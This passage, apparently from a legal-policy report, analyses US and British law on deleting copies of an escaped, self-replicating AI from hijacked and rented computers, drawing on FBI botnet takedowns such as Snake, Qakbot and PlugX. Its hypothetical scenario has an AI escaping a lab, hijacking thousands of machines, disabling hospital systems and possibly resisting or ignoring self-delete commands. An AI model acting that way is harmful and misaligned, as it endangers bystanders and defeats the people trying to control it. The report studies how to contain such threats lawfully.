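If some of the 3,000 computers were in Britain, the programmer and the company would also have broken British law. Section 3 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* covers anyone who knowingly does an unauthorised act to a computer and either intends to impair its operation, hinder access to data or impair a program, or is reckless about doing so. Doing an act includes causing someone else to do it, so prosecutors could charge the company directly without proving a conspiracy. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison.

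Section 3ZA applies when an unauthorised act causes, or creates a significant risk of, serious damage, for example to human welfare or the economy, if the person intends that damage or is reckless about it. Releasing a hunting program that reached a hospital might therefore be an offence even if nobody was harmed. The maximum sentence is 14 years in prison, or life in the most serious cases.

British law can also apply before the program is released. Section 3A, which the CPS's *Computer Misuse Act* guidance for prosecutors sets out, covers making, supplying or obtaining a tool for use in one of these offences. The programmer could commit this offence by writing the program for the job, and the company by obtaining it. US federal law has no equally broad offence of making such a tool, although agreeing to use it would already be a conspiracy. A good motive is no defence in either country,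 but British prosecutors must consider whether a prosecution is in the public interest.

The two countries' laws are similar partly because both have joined the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime. It requires members to criminalise certain acts done intentionally and "without right". Article 4 covers damaging or deleting data, though a country may limit the offence to cases of serious harm. Article 5 covers seriously hindering the operation of a computer system. Article 6 covers making or obtaining tools designed mainly for such offences, with an exception for authorised testing or protection. The programmer could not use that exception merely by calling his program protective, because the computers' owners had not authorised it.

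### Possible defences

The owner's consent is the only strong defence. The freight company may delete anything from its own servers, and the programmer may do it for the company. He may also clean a stranger's computer with the stranger's permission. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 expressly allows companies to take defensive measures on other people's systems with permission, but Olsen and colleagues note that it does not cover measures that destroy or substantially harm someone else's system. Congress has let the act lapse and renewed it more than once, so companies have to check whether it is in force.

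Getting consent from thousands of people takes time, especially when the freight company knows only their computers' network addresses. Sometimes one party can consent for many. A cloud provider's terms usually let it suspend customers who misuse its machines, so the freight company might clear several hundred hosts with a few phone calls.

An AI's developer that hired the programmer to delete its own stolen weights would have a better claim than the freight company, because it owns the rights in the file. But the authorisation the CFAA requires is for the computer, and the developer's rights in a file do not include a right to enter the machine that holds it. Some American courts have allowed people to go onto another person's land to recover their belongings, and the developer could try to extend that rule to computers. This would be very risky, because the rule is a defence to a trespass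 lawsuit and the developer would be facing a criminal charge. The claim fails for an open-weight model, because the developer gave everyone permission to download it.

Defence of property is more appealing to victims. The Cipher Brief's *The Forty-Year Cyber Policy Failure Congress Refuses to Address* compares a homeowner, who may use force against a burglar, with a hospital's security chief who watches thieves copy the hospital's files. If she follows the files to the next computer to interrupt the transfer, she commits a federal crime. The comparison has limits, because she may still throw the intruder out of the hospital's own network, just as the homeowner may throw the burglar out of the house. What the freight company did was more like breaking into 3,000 neighbours' houses because a burglar had passed through them. Olsen and colleagues conclude that the CFAA and federal privacy law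 prohibit most such counterattacks, even in self-defence.

#### Necessity

A defendant who pleads necessity claims to have committed an offence to avoid a greater harm. American courts that accept this defence usually require that the harm was imminent, that the defendant chose the lesser evil and reasonably expected the act to prevent the harm, and that no lawful alternative existed.

The necessity defence may not exist in federal cases. In *United States v. Oakland Cannabis Buyers' Cooperative* (2001), a group that supplied marijuana to seriously ill patients argued that the patients needed it. The US Supreme Court called it an open question whether federal judges may ever recognise a necessity defence that no statute provides, though three of the eight justices who took part objected to raising that doubt. The Court also held that the defence cannot succeed if Congress has already weighed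 the competing interests and made its choice. A prosecutor could argue that Congress made such a choice about hacking when it exempted government agencies but not private citizens. Many states have necessity statutes, so the programmer would have a better chance against a state charge.

Even where the defence is available, the freight company would have trouble meeting every requirement. It had lawful alternatives, including the police, the cloud companies and a civil court. If it had spent a week negotiating the price with the hacker, that would weaken its claim that there was an emergency. It would also have to show that deleting 2,900 copies could reasonably be expected to stop the harm. If the surviving copies replaced the deleted ones within two days, the company would have caused damage for very little benefit.

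A necessity defence would be stronger in a much smaller case. Suppose a hospital technician sees that an AI on a neighbouring company's server is about to shut down the ventilators. Nobody at the company answers the phone, so he deletes that one copy. A jury might well sympathise, and a state court might let the jury consider necessity. The defence suits a single person with minutes to act far better than it suits a commissioned hunt across thousands of machines.

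### Attempts to legalise hack-back

American politicians have repeatedly proposed letting private victims hack back, meaning enter someone else's computer to stop or undo an attack. The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, introduced in 2017 and again in 2019, would have given victims a defence to prosecution under the CFAA. The Cipher Brief notes that neither version reached a floor vote.

The bill would have done little for the freight company. After notifying the FBI, victims could have entered an attacker's computer to identify the attacker or disrupt the attack. They could not have destroyed other people's data there or broken into an innocent person's computer that the attacker was using, and most of the AI's hosts would be innocent people's computers. A developer deleting its own weights from a thief's machine would have had a better case, but people harmed by the operation could still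 have sued.

More recent bills would revive letters of marque, licences that governments once gave to private shipowners to capture enemy vessels. The United States has issued none since the War of 1812, according to KSL's *Mike Lee runs bill allowing American hackers to target foreign cyberthreats*. The U.S. Congress' *Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act of 2025* (2025) would let the president license private parties to seize people and property involved in cybercrime outside the United States, and would require each licence holder to post a bond. David Schweikert, the Arizona congressman who introduced the bill, argued in his office's *Schweikert Introduces Cybercrime Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act* (2025) that current tools were "failing to keep pace" with criminals. The bill went to the House Committee on Foreign Affairs. Uren (2025) predicted in *America Wants to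 Hack the Planet* that it would not pass as drafted, although he liked the idea of using private hackers in some circumstances.

Senator Mike Lee introduced a broader bill in July 2026 that would license private cyber operations against foreign attackers and protect licence holders from lawsuits over the authorised work, according to his office's *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks* (2026). Licence holders would have to log their activities and could not knowingly target US citizens. By September the bill was "going nowhere", in Hardy's words. Neither letters-of-marque bill would make it legal to search through computers in American homes and offices.

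The Trump administration has changed its position. Its cyber strategy of March 2026 promised to "unleash the private sector" through incentives to identify and disrupt hostile networks. Officials quickly denied that this meant hack-back. One told European officials, "We're not interested in fighting pirates with pirates," according to The Record. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, also ruled out offensive campaigns by companies, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Yet Another Blog About Cyber Operations* recounts. The August memorandum then allowed companies to carry out such campaigns, but only under government control.

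The memorandum does not change the anti-hacking laws (KMUW, *Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals*, 2026). In mid-October the administration was still preparing to staff the programme and had not settled how to pay or protect the companies, according to *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *American Hackers-for-Hire Proposal Sparks Heavy Criticism* (Waterman, 2026) reported in July that a Senate committee had approved a similar pilot scheme for private-sector hacking.

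### Whether private hunting should be legal

Supporters of private hacking argue mainly that the police cannot keep up. In *Trump's Private Hacker Memo Is the Right Idea* (2026), Uren writes that the plan addresses a real problem. In Hardy's summary of his case, the FBI can pursue only the highest-priority groups, while the National Security Agency and the military's Cyber Command have other work. Some large companies have intelligence capabilities close to a state's, according to CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, and they can see attacks on their own networks as they happen.

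Speed would matter even more against an AI whose copies double every day. Government supervision could use up much of the time that private firms are supposed to save. CSIS warns that it may take months to establish whether a criminal group works for a foreign state, and the opportunity to act may have passed by then.

Critics worry about mistakes. Attackers hide behind other people's computers and leave false clues, so a company may hit the wrong target. Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security firm Veracode, told NPR that an attack on a criminal's data centre could take down a hospital's servers, as KMUW reports. If the attacker works for a foreign government, that government may retaliate against the company or treat the operation as an American attack. Schneier calls hack-back "an incredibly dumb idea" in *Is “Hackback” Official US Cybersecurity Strategy?*

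These objections don't all apply equally to a rogue AI. The programmer can recognise a known weights file without knowing who sent it, so false clues about the attacker matter less. Retaliation is also less likely if no government stands behind the AI. But harm to bystanders is a much greater concern than in an ordinary operation against criminals, because a company that hunts an AI across hijacked computers deliberately enters bystanders' machines thousands of times. A company that attacks a ransomware gang targets the gang's own servers, though it may damage someone else's by accident.

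For that reason, the need for speed is a much better argument for quick government approval than for a general right to hack back. The freight company could not have tested its program on the clinic's computer, and it had no reason to cover the clinic's losses unless a court ordered it to. Somebody outside the company should check the target list before the company releases the program, and the clinic needs to know whom it can sue afterwards.

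### The lawful route: a civil court order

The freight company can ask a judge for help instead. Microsoft has done this since February 2010, when a federal court in Virginia ordered the disconnection of 277 internet domains that criminals used to control a botnet called Waledac. Microsoft's lawyers typically sue the unknown operators as "John Does", claiming violations of the CFAA and misuse of Microsoft's trademarks. They first ask the judge to act without notifying the defendants, who would otherwise move their servers. Such an emergency order normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it, and the judge can require Microsoft to put up money to compensate anyone the order wrongly harms.

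Microsoft used this method in 2025 against Lumma, a program that steals passwords and bank details. Criminals rented it from its developers and installed it on victims' computers. Between 16 March and 16 May, Microsoft counted more than 394,000 infected Windows machines. It filed suit in a federal court in Georgia on 13 May and announced the result on 21 May. Under the court's order, it seized about 2,300 domains or had them suspended or blocked. The Justice Department seized Lumma's central control system at the same time.

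The infected computers had used those domains to find the criminals' servers. Microsoft redirected more than 1,300 domains to its own servers, so an infected computer that tried to send stolen passwords to the criminals through one of those domains reached Microsoft instead. Microsoft could also see the computer's network address and help warn its owner. Lumma stayed on the computer until the owner or an anti-virus program removed it. Its operators rebuilt much of their network within weeks.

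The order therefore gave Microsoft control of the domains that Lumma needed, but no general right to enter 394,000 computers and delete files. Microsoft went a little further in 2013 against the Citadel botnet. After it took over the botnet's domains, infected computers that contacted those domains downloaded a new settings file, which let the computers reach anti-virus websites that Citadel had blocked. A Swiss security researcher objected that Microsoft had changed settings on people's computers without their consent. Even then, Microsoft relied on the computers to contact it and left their owners to remove Citadel.

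Court approval does not prevent every mistake. In 2014 a judge in Nevada let Microsoft take control of domains belonging to No-IP, a company whose service criminals were abusing. Microsoft's servers could not handle the legitimate traffic, and by No-IP's account millions of innocent users lost service. Microsoft returned the domains within days, but deleted files would have been harder to restore.

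A similar order could help against an AI that depends on something a company controls. The judge could direct cloud companies to suspend the machines the AI rents, or domain registries to redirect addresses that its copies use to communicate. Microsoft has sued people who used stolen credentials to reach its AI services, and again won control of a website they relied on. It is less clear whom the freight company could sue if nobody operated the AI. The company might name the unknown people who released the AI, or its developer.

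*Private Sector Hackers*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, argues that American courts probably lack the speed and technical expertise to approve effective cyber operations. The Lumma case supports the point about speed, since an AI whose copies doubled daily would have multiplied 256-fold in the eight days between the filing and the announcement. But faster court approval would not help much against copies that run on hijacked computers and never contact a central server. American authorities have used a remote-access warrant when they wanted to remove software from such machines themselves.

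## Deleting software on private computers under a court warrant

A remote-access warrant lets police enter computers over a network, including those of people they don't suspect of anything. Since 2021 the FBI has used such warrants to delete malware from machines in American homes and offices. This is the closest lawful practice to sending out a program that deletes copies of an AI.

### What the rule requires

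Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure governs federal search warrants. An FBI agent or a federal prosecutor applies to a magistrate judge, a federal judge who handles warrants and other preliminary matters. The agent swears to the facts in a written affidavit. The judge hears only from the government and decides whether there is probable cause, meaning a fair probability that someone has committed a crime and that the search will find evidence of it or things used to commit it.

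Until 2016, judges could issue warrants only for property in their own district, with limited exceptions (Center for Democracy & Technology, *Proposed Changes to Rule 41*, 2016). The United States has 94 federal districts, so investigators searching computers across the country might have needed warrants from dozens of judges. Paragraph (b)(6) of Rule 41, which took effect in December 2016, lets one judge authorise remote searches in other districts in two situations.

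Part (A) of the paragraph applies when someone has used technology to hide where a computer or its data is. Part (B) is meant for botnets. For part (B), the *Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure* require that investigators be looking into a violation of section 1030(a)(5), the part of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act that covers damage to computers. The computers they want to enter must already have been damaged without authorisation and must be in five or more districts. The judge can sit in any district where activities related to the crime may have occurred.

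If an application meets these conditions, the judge may let agents search the computers over a network and "seize or copy" the information stored on them. The agents normally have 14 days to do this. They must make reasonable efforts to give each owner a copy of the warrant, by email if necessary. The judge can delay that notice if telling owners at once might, for example, lead someone to destroy evidence. The delay can usually last up to 30 days after the search, but the judge can allow longer if the facts justify it.

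The Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, spent several years considering the amendment that created this power, and the Supreme Court sent it to Congress on 28 April 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Digital Searches and Seizures*. Congress never voted for the amendment, but it became law because Congress did not block it.

### Coreflood and the Exchange servers

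The US government's first operation against a botnet, in 2011, relied mostly on the owners of infected computers to remove the malware. Edgar (2024) recounts in *Recent Botnet Takedowns Allow U.S. Government to Reach Into Private Devices* that the FBI gave internet providers the addresses of machines infected with Coreflood, and the providers told their customers how to remove it. The number of infected machines in the United States fell from almost 800,000 to under 100,000. Under a civil court order, the government also replaced the botnet's control servers and sent commands that stopped Coreflood from running. It deleted the program only where owners had agreed.

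Edgar, a former government privacy official, thinks the remaining 100,000 machines show the limits of voluntary methods. Ten years later, in 2021, the FBI obtained a warrant to delete software from servers without waiting for their owners to act. A Chinese hacking group called Hafnium had broken into Microsoft Exchange email servers and installed web shells, small programs that let the hackers return and give orders. Microsoft released a fix, but many organisations did not install it. The FBI used the web shells on hundreds of servers to order the shells to delete themselves. European police had similarly used the Retadup and Emotet botnets to clean infected computers.

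The legal scholar James Dempsey said at the time that the government had "crossed a Rubicon". The FBI had entered the computers of people it did not suspect of a crime, and they would find out only afterwards, if at all.

### Snake: eight computers

Snake was spying software that Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) began developing in 2003. It turned infected computers into relays, so documents stolen from a NATO government could pass through an American company's server on their way to Russia. In *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41 for a Warrant* (2023), sworn on 4 May, FBI special agent Forry asked a magistrate judge in New York for permission to disable Snake on eight American computers.

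The FBI had learned to recognise Snake's traffic and followed it from one victim to the next. In 2016 it found Snake at an organisation in San Jose, California, which let agents scan its computers and then monitor them. Traffic from those computers led the agents to a second victim in Syracuse, New York, and eventually to others. But one owner agreed to a scan and refused monitoring, and another would not cooperate at all.

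The FBI wrote a program called PERSEUS to test suspect computers remotely by imitating the first messages that one Snake-infected computer sends to another. An infected machine gave a reply unique to Snake, while a clean one treated the messages as ordinary traffic and might return a web page. All eight computers had given Snake's reply at least once between 3 March and 3 May.

PERSEUS could also send Snake's built-in commands, which the FBI planned to use to stop Snake and overwrite essential parts of it. Forry swore that the FBI had tested this extensively and that infected computers worked normally afterwards. The commands would have no effect on an uninfected computer because it could not interpret them.

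According to the affidavit, the computers were "damaged" under the rule because the FSB had impaired the integrity of their data and programs by installing Snake. They were in exactly five districts: Oregon, South Carolina, Connecticut, northern Georgia and eastern California.

None of the computers was in the judge's district, the Eastern District of New York. According to the affidavit, the only infected computer there had belonged to an organisation that closed down and threw the machine away. That connection was still sufficient, because the law requires only that related activities may have occurred in the judge's district.

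Forry gave two reasons for acting remotely. The FBI had too few Snake specialists to visit every site at once, and if it cleaned the machines one by one, the FSB might notice and strengthen Snake's defences elsewhere. To avoid alerting the FSB, Forry also asked to delay notifying the owners for up to 30 days. The warrant covered only the eight computers it named. Foreign governments were to deal with infected machines in their own countries on the same day.

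### Qakbot: 200,000 computers

In August 2023 the FBI asked a court, in a 12-page affidavit, for permission to put its own software on about 200,000 American computers. Those computers were infected with Qakbot, malware that spread mainly through spam email and whose operators sold ransomware gangs access to infected machines. Each infected computer tried to contact the operators every one to four minutes. Its messages passed through other infected computers and then through rented servers to the machine that controlled the botnet.

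The FBI had already entered the operators' computers and obtained their encryption keys. The application, which the US Department of Justice (2023) has published, describes an operation in four steps:

1. The FBI identifies the infected computers that are currently serving as relays.
2. Using Qakbot's own commands, it tells each relay to install an FBI-written module with a new encryption key, which locks out the operators.
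3. It tells the relays to send their traffic to an FBI server instead of the operators' servers.
4. When other infected computers make their regular contact, the FBI server tells them to download a second file, the "Qakbot Uninstaller", which cuts them off from the botnet.

The Qakbot operation resembles a hunting program much more closely than the Snake operation does. The FBI installed new code on strangers' computers, and some of those computers passed the uninstaller on to others. But the code travelled only along connections that Qakbot had opened, so it could not enter a clean machine.

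The application covers any machine in the United States that has Qakbot and is in contact with the botnet. It lists no individual computers, but it names ten districts where such machines appeared to be. The FBI said it had tested both files extensively and examined their source code to make sure they would not harm the computers. It did not claim that the computers would be clean afterwards, since any ransomware or password-stealing program that Qakbot had already installed would stay.

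The documents are surprisingly vague about deletion. The list of things to be seized includes encryption keys, server lists and network addresses, but not Qakbot itself. The permission to distribute the uninstaller is in the affidavit, which the list refers to.

### The KV botnet and PlugX

The warrant against the KV botnet, from the winter of 2023–24, is more direct, authorising the FBI to seize infected routers "by deleting the KV Botnet malware". Volt Typhoon, a group of hackers sponsored by China, had taken over hundreds of old American home and office routers to disguise where their attacks came from. The manufacturers no longer fixed security flaws in these models. According to Edgar, prosecutors obtained four almost identical warrants from magistrate judges in Houston.

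The FBI planned to find infected routers by sending the botnet's own command, then delete the malware and change some settings so the hackers could not reconnect. It said internal tests had shown no effect on the routers' legitimate functions. Restarting a router would also have removed the malware, but most owners did not know they needed to. A restart would also undo the FBI's changes, leaving the router open to the same attack.

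PlugX was malware that a Chinese group called Mustang Panda used to steal files. One variant spread through USB devices, and every copy of it contacted the same server. A French security company discovered that server in September 2023, and French police had taken control of it by July 2024, as Courthouse News reports. At least 45,000 American network addresses had contacted it by the end of 2024.

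PlugX already had a self-delete command. The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure* (2024) explains how the FBI and the French police would use it. When an infected computer contacted the server, they would ask for its network address, and if the address was American they would order PlugX to delete itself and its files. The FBI again said that it had tested the command and that legitimate files were not affected.

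The FBI needed nine consecutive warrants because each lasted only 14 days and infected computers made contact at different times. The first was issued on 28 August 2024 and the last expired on 3 January 2025. According to the US Department of Justice, the operation cleaned about 4,258 American computers and networks. The self-delete command removed PlugX from computers, but an infected USB stick could later bring it back.

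In each operation from the Exchange servers to PlugX, investigators sent commands through the malware itself. This solved most of the problems with using a program that has to search for its target. Investigators could identify infected computers by their responses, the malware already gave the FBI access, and clean computers could not execute the commands. The FBI therefore ran almost no risk of deleting unrelated files.

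### Seizing domains, and entering without a control channel

Investigators can often stop malware without changing anything on the victims' computers. QScan, a Chinese tool that found and infected household devices, and QTRouter, which hid attacks behind them, could not work without internet domains written into their code. In August 2026 the Justice Department seized the domains and both tools stopped working, according to Help Net Security's *FBI takes down China-linked hacking network*. Uren (2026), in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting*, points out that the tools were vulnerable because their domains were fixed.

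In March 2026, American investigators also seized domains and virtual servers used by four botnets, which together had more than three million devices, according to Alaska Native News' *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets for attacks targeting victims worldwide*. One of the botnets was Kimwolf, which Anthropic later used to estimate how far an AI worm could spread.

Sometimes the FBI has no malware to command and changes a device's settings instead. Russian military intelligence, the GRU, had stolen passwords for thousands of TP-Link routers worldwide and changed their settings so that some users reached fake copies of sites such as Microsoft Outlook. In April 2026 the FBI sent commands that restored the settings on routers in the United States and blocked the GRU's way in. iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies* reports that the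 FBI got into the routers the same way the GRU had.

That operation, Masquerade, matters for AI because the FBI could not rely on malware to tell infected machines from clean ones. It had to know which routers the GRU had altered and how each router model would react. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of DNS Hijacking Network* states that the government tested the commands on the affected routers' hardware and software, with help from MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Owners could reverse the changes with a reset button.

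The most recent case, in November 2026, concerned Gootloader, malware that criminals spread through hacked websites. The US Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) announced that investigators had removed it from more than 100 servers. Gootloader had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018, far more than the number of servers that spread it. Help Net Security's *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* (2026) reports that the wider international operation cleaned 681 websites in total.

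### Whether deleting is seizing

Rule 41 allows agents to search, seize and copy, but it doesn't mention deletion. When police seize a gun, they keep it as evidence and the owner can ask a court to return it, but if they delete a file without keeping a copy, they have nothing to return.

In the KV affidavit, the FBI replies that a router hackers used to commit crimes is an "instrumentality" of those crimes, like a getaway car, and that a warrant can authorise agents to seize it. The affidavit cites *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), in which the Supreme Court defined a seizure as a meaningful interference with someone's possession of property. The FBI argues that deleting software from a router is a seizure because it interferes with the owner's control of the router.

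*Jacobsen* helps the government more than the short quotation in the affidavit suggests. Federal agents in that case destroyed a tiny amount of white powder by testing it for cocaine. The Court treated the destruction as a seizure because the loss was permanent, but found it reasonable without a warrant, partly because the amount was so small.

But the case explains what counts as a seizure under the Constitution's Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches and seizures. It does not establish that "seize" means the same thing in Rule 41, which refers to seizing or copying information. An interference can be serious enough to require a warrant even if Rule 41 does not let a judge approve it.

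The FBI also notes that the committee that drafted the 2016 amendment expected investigators to search and seize information by "remotely installing software" on many victims' computers with one warrant. The FBI argues that deleting malware and changing settings is less invasive than installing software. This argument is reasonable for a router that returns to its previous state when restarted. It is less convincing for a company's server, where installing a small monitoring program might do no harm but deleting the wrong file could stop the business.

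Supporters of the amendment said in 2016 that it gave the government no new powers. The Federalist Society's *Amendments to Federal Criminal Rule 41 Address Venue, Not Hacking Powers* (2016) argued that it only relaxed the geographic limits on a judge's warrants. If so, the power to delete must already have been covered by the word "seize" in the old rule.

### Owners who have done nothing wrong

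The owners of infected computers are victims of the crime, but the FBI argues that a warrant has never depended on the owner's guilt. It cites *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), in which the Supreme Court upheld a police search of a student newspaper's office for photographs of a violent demonstration, although nobody suspected the newspaper of wrongdoing.

*Zurcher* is a good answer to the claim that police may not enter an innocent person's property, but it gives less support for changing what they find there. The officers in that case were looking for photographs as evidence, whereas the FBI enters a router mainly to stop future attacks. Edgar thinks this is cybersecurity work presented as criminal investigation, since the foreign hackers will almost certainly never face trial.

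Owners also learn about the entry late. In the KV application, the government asked to delay notice by up to 60 days. In the PlugX operation, the FBI asked in December 2024 to delay notice until 11 January 2025, so someone whose computer it had cleaned in August might have heard nothing for more than four months. Even then, the FBI planned to send the notices to internet providers and ask them to tell their customers.

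Early notice might well have warned the hackers, so some delay was justified. The reason owners could not object afterwards is less clear. An owner whose server stopped working during the delay would have had no reason to suspect the FBI, and might have paid someone to look for a fault that the FBI could have explained.

### One judge for the whole country

The Fourth Amendment requires a warrant to describe "particularly" the place to be searched and the things to be seized. The Snake warrant clearly met this requirement, but the Qakbot and PlugX warrants described a method for finding infected computers, so neither the judge nor the FBI knew in advance exactly whose computers the FBI would enter. The government argues that this is specific enough because the description identifies the software and the machines that have it.

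The argument is strong for malware that answers a secret command, because the method identifies infected machines more reliably than a street address identifies the right flat. It would be much weaker for a program that had to look through everyone's files to find its target.

Professor Orin Kerr, who sat on the subcommittee that considered the amendment, proposed a version that would have allowed remote searches only when investigators did not know where a computer was and could not reasonably find out. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, quoted his proposal in its comments on the rule. The FBI knew the city of every computer in the Snake warrant, so under Kerr's version it would probably have needed warrants from judges in all five districts. Getting separate warrants would have been manageable for Snake's eight computers but far more difficult for Qakbot.

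The Congressional Research Service listed forum shopping among the concerns about the amendment. Prosecutors who can choose among many districts may go to a judge they expect to agree. That judge hears only from them and usually cannot check the FBI's claims about testing. The judge who approved the Qakbot uninstaller had one paragraph about testing.

In 2015 the FBI took over Playpen, a website for images of child sexual abuse, and used a single warrant to identify visitors by sending software to their computers. Several courts held the warrant invalid because it reached computers outside the judge's district. They generally still let prosecutors use the evidence because the investigators had acted in good faith, as in *United States v. Taylor*. The 2016 amendment dealt with the territorial problem, but those rulings do not settle whether a judge may order deletion.

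The Playpen defendants could challenge the warrant because prosecutors were using the evidence it produced against them. A person whose router the FBI has cleaned faces no charges and may have no loss worth suing over. Hackers in Moscow or Beijing are unlikely to appear in a US court to contest a warrant under Rule 41. Judges might therefore approve many deletions before anyone challenged one in court.

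### How far the power could grow

Edgar worries mainly about what a future government might delete. He asks what would stop it from using the same theory against file-sharing programs, or against software that helps someone get an abortion where abortion is a crime. If Congress banned strong encryption, the government might try to remove encrypted messaging apps from people's phones.

Part (B) of the rule would not allow most of this. Someone who installs a messaging app on her own phone has not damaged it without authorisation, and part (B) covers only investigations of computer damage, not of copyright or abortion. Part (A) is more dangerous because it does not require damage. It applies to any federal crime if someone has used technology to hide the computer's location, as many people do by using a VPN. A judge would still have to find probable cause, but if seizing includes deleting,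 part (A) may already cover some of Edgar's examples.

He calls the deletions a cybersecurity success with no apparent harm so far and wants them to continue, but he wants Congress to authorise them separately for cases where voluntary methods have failed. His proposed law would cover only devices hijacked from innocent owners. Courts could get independent technical advice, and the government would have to report afterwards on its mistakes and on whether the operation had worked. This seems better than Rule 41, especially the independent advice, because a judge has no good way to tell whether the FBI's own tests were thorough.

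### Applying the rule to a distributed AI

Suppose the freight company takes its list of 3,000 machines to the FBI instead of hiring a programmer. The AI has hijacked 2,400 of them, all in American homes and small businesses. Another 400 are cloud servers the AI has rented, and 200 are abroad. The FBI wants to delete every copy of the AI.

To get a warrant, the FBI needs enough evidence to convince a judge that a crime has probably occurred. The offence in Section 1030(a)(5) requires a person or company to have acted intentionally. Intent is easy to show if a criminal released the AI, but if the AI escaped from a laboratory because of a careless mistake, perhaps nobody committed that offence. The FBI could investigate whether someone did, but it could not get a warrant without that evidence. Rule 41 was written for malware controlled by criminals, and it fits least well when nobody controls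 the copies.

If there was a crime, the 2,400 hijacked computers are probably "damaged". The FBI argued in the KV case that installing unauthorised malware impairs a device's integrity. Installing an AI without permission should do the same. The machines would almost certainly be in five or more districts. If the FBI acted earlier, when copies were in only three districts, part (B) would not apply and it would normally have to go to a judge in each one.

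Part (B) would not cover the 400 rented servers if the AI pays its bills and uses them as any customer might, because nobody has damaged them. It also would not cover a business that had chosen to run the same open-weight model on its own undamaged computers, even if the file was identical to the AI's. Part (A) might apply to the rented servers if the AI has hidden their location, but the FBI would usually not need to enter them remotely, because the cloud companies could switch them off. Deleting copies abroad would require help from other governments, as it did in the Snake operation.

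#### Getting in

A warrant permits the FBI to enter the 2,400 computers, but the FBI still needs a technical way to do so. If one server directs all the copies, as in Anthropic's experiment with eight simulated devices, the FBI might seize it and use it to send commands. A swarm of independent copies may have no such server. The FBI could try to impersonate whoever gives the agents instructions and tell them to delete themselves, but a language model might refuse or misinterpret the instruction, whereas PlugX's self-delete command did the same thing every time.

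Without a control channel, the FBI would have to enter through a weakness in the hosts, as it did in Masquerade. In Masquerade it could test its method on a few models of router, but the 2,400 computers might have hundreds of combinations of hardware and software. The AI might also have closed the weakness it used to get in. An FBI agent could not honestly swear, as Forry did, that extensive testing had shown the computers would work normally afterwards.

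#### Staying within the warrant

A hunting program that spreads by itself would be even harder to approve. If it entered every machine it could reach, it would enter clean ones, which part (B) does not cover because they are not damaged. It might also cross a border within seconds. The judge could approve a program that the FBI sent separately to each identified host, or one that moved only along the AI's own connections, as the Qakbot uninstaller moved along the botnet's. A program like Welchia, which looked for new computers on its own, could not be limited to a list of identified hosts.

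For a networked AI, the warrant's list of computers would soon be out of date. The FBI had last tested three of the eight Snake computers on 3 March, more than two months before the planned operation on 8 May. Those results probably still held, because Snake stayed on some machines for years. An AI that can install a new copy in about an hour could have left most of the listed machines in that time and occupied thousands of others.

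The PlugX warrants offer a partial solution. They covered any American computer that contacted a particular server, so the FBI did not need a new warrant for each new infection. A judge could similarly issue a warrant for any American computer that sent the AI's characteristic messages, but it might no longer apply if the AI changed its messages or files. A broader warrant, such as one for any computer running an unauthorised language model, would still apply, but the FBI would have to search many people's files to learn what they had authorised.

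The AI might also resist. When the FBI disrupted a Chinese-run botnet of more than 200,000 devices in 2024, the hackers tried and failed to stop the operation, according to the US Department of Justice's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People’s Republic of China*. An AI with a copy on every host could react separately on each one.

#### How long a warrant takes

The judge is unlikely to be the main cause of delay. Agents can swear to an affidavit by telephone, and in both the Snake and Qakbot cases the judge administered the oath remotely. Preparation took much longer. The FBI spent years learning how Snake communicated, and eleven months passed between the discovery of the PlugX server and the first warrant. If copies of an AI doubled daily, waiting even a day for a judge would leave twice as many to delete, but letting the FBI act without a warrant would not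 give it a working program any sooner.

A warrant would also let the freelance programmer work lawfully. The FBI could hire him to write and test the program, while its agents sent it to the computers named or described in the warrant. Federal law lets other people help an officer carry out a search if the officer asks them to and is present. The exemption for lawfully authorised investigations would then rest on a judge's order, which would protect him much better than a private contract with the freight company.

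## What the executive, the military and intelligence agencies may do inside their own country

Suppose the AI that infected the freight company's servers has started disabling hospital computers, and the president does not want to wait for the FBI to apply for a warrant. She orders Cyber Command to delete every copy immediately, including those on the 2,400 hijacked computers in American homes and small businesses. An officer calls the freelance programmer and asks him to help.

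No law gives an American president a general power to do whatever an emergency requires. The president's lawyers would have to find a statute or a part of the Constitution that covers an order to destroy the AI, and the statutes they would probably turn to don't mention deleting files from private computers. The Fourth Amendment's limits on searches and seizures would also apply.

### Entering without a warrant

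Police can enter a building without a warrant if waiting for one would endanger someone or let a suspect escape or destroy evidence. Courts call these exigent circumstances. In *Michigan v. Tyler* (1978), the Supreme Court held that firefighters need no warrant to enter a burning building and may stay for a reasonable time to find out how the fire began, but that investigators who returned weeks later needed one.

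If a copy on one computer was about to shut off a hospital's ventilators, FBI agents could probably enter that computer and delete the copy. Entering the other computers that hold copies would be harder to justify. The government could compare each copy to a spark that might restart a fire, and the comparison is good if the copies are multiplying by the hour. But judges usually ask whether there was an emergency at the place the officers entered, and an idle copy on someone's television box may threaten nobody that day.

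The exception also ends when the emergency does. In *Mincey v. Arizona* (1978), police searched a flat for four days after a shooting, and the Court held that they should have got a warrant because nobody inside was still in danger. Agents can reach a judge by telephone, so a hunt that lasted for weeks would need a warrant almost from the start. Exigent circumstances excuse only the lack of a warrant, and do not give soldiers any new power to enter homes.

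### Sending in the military

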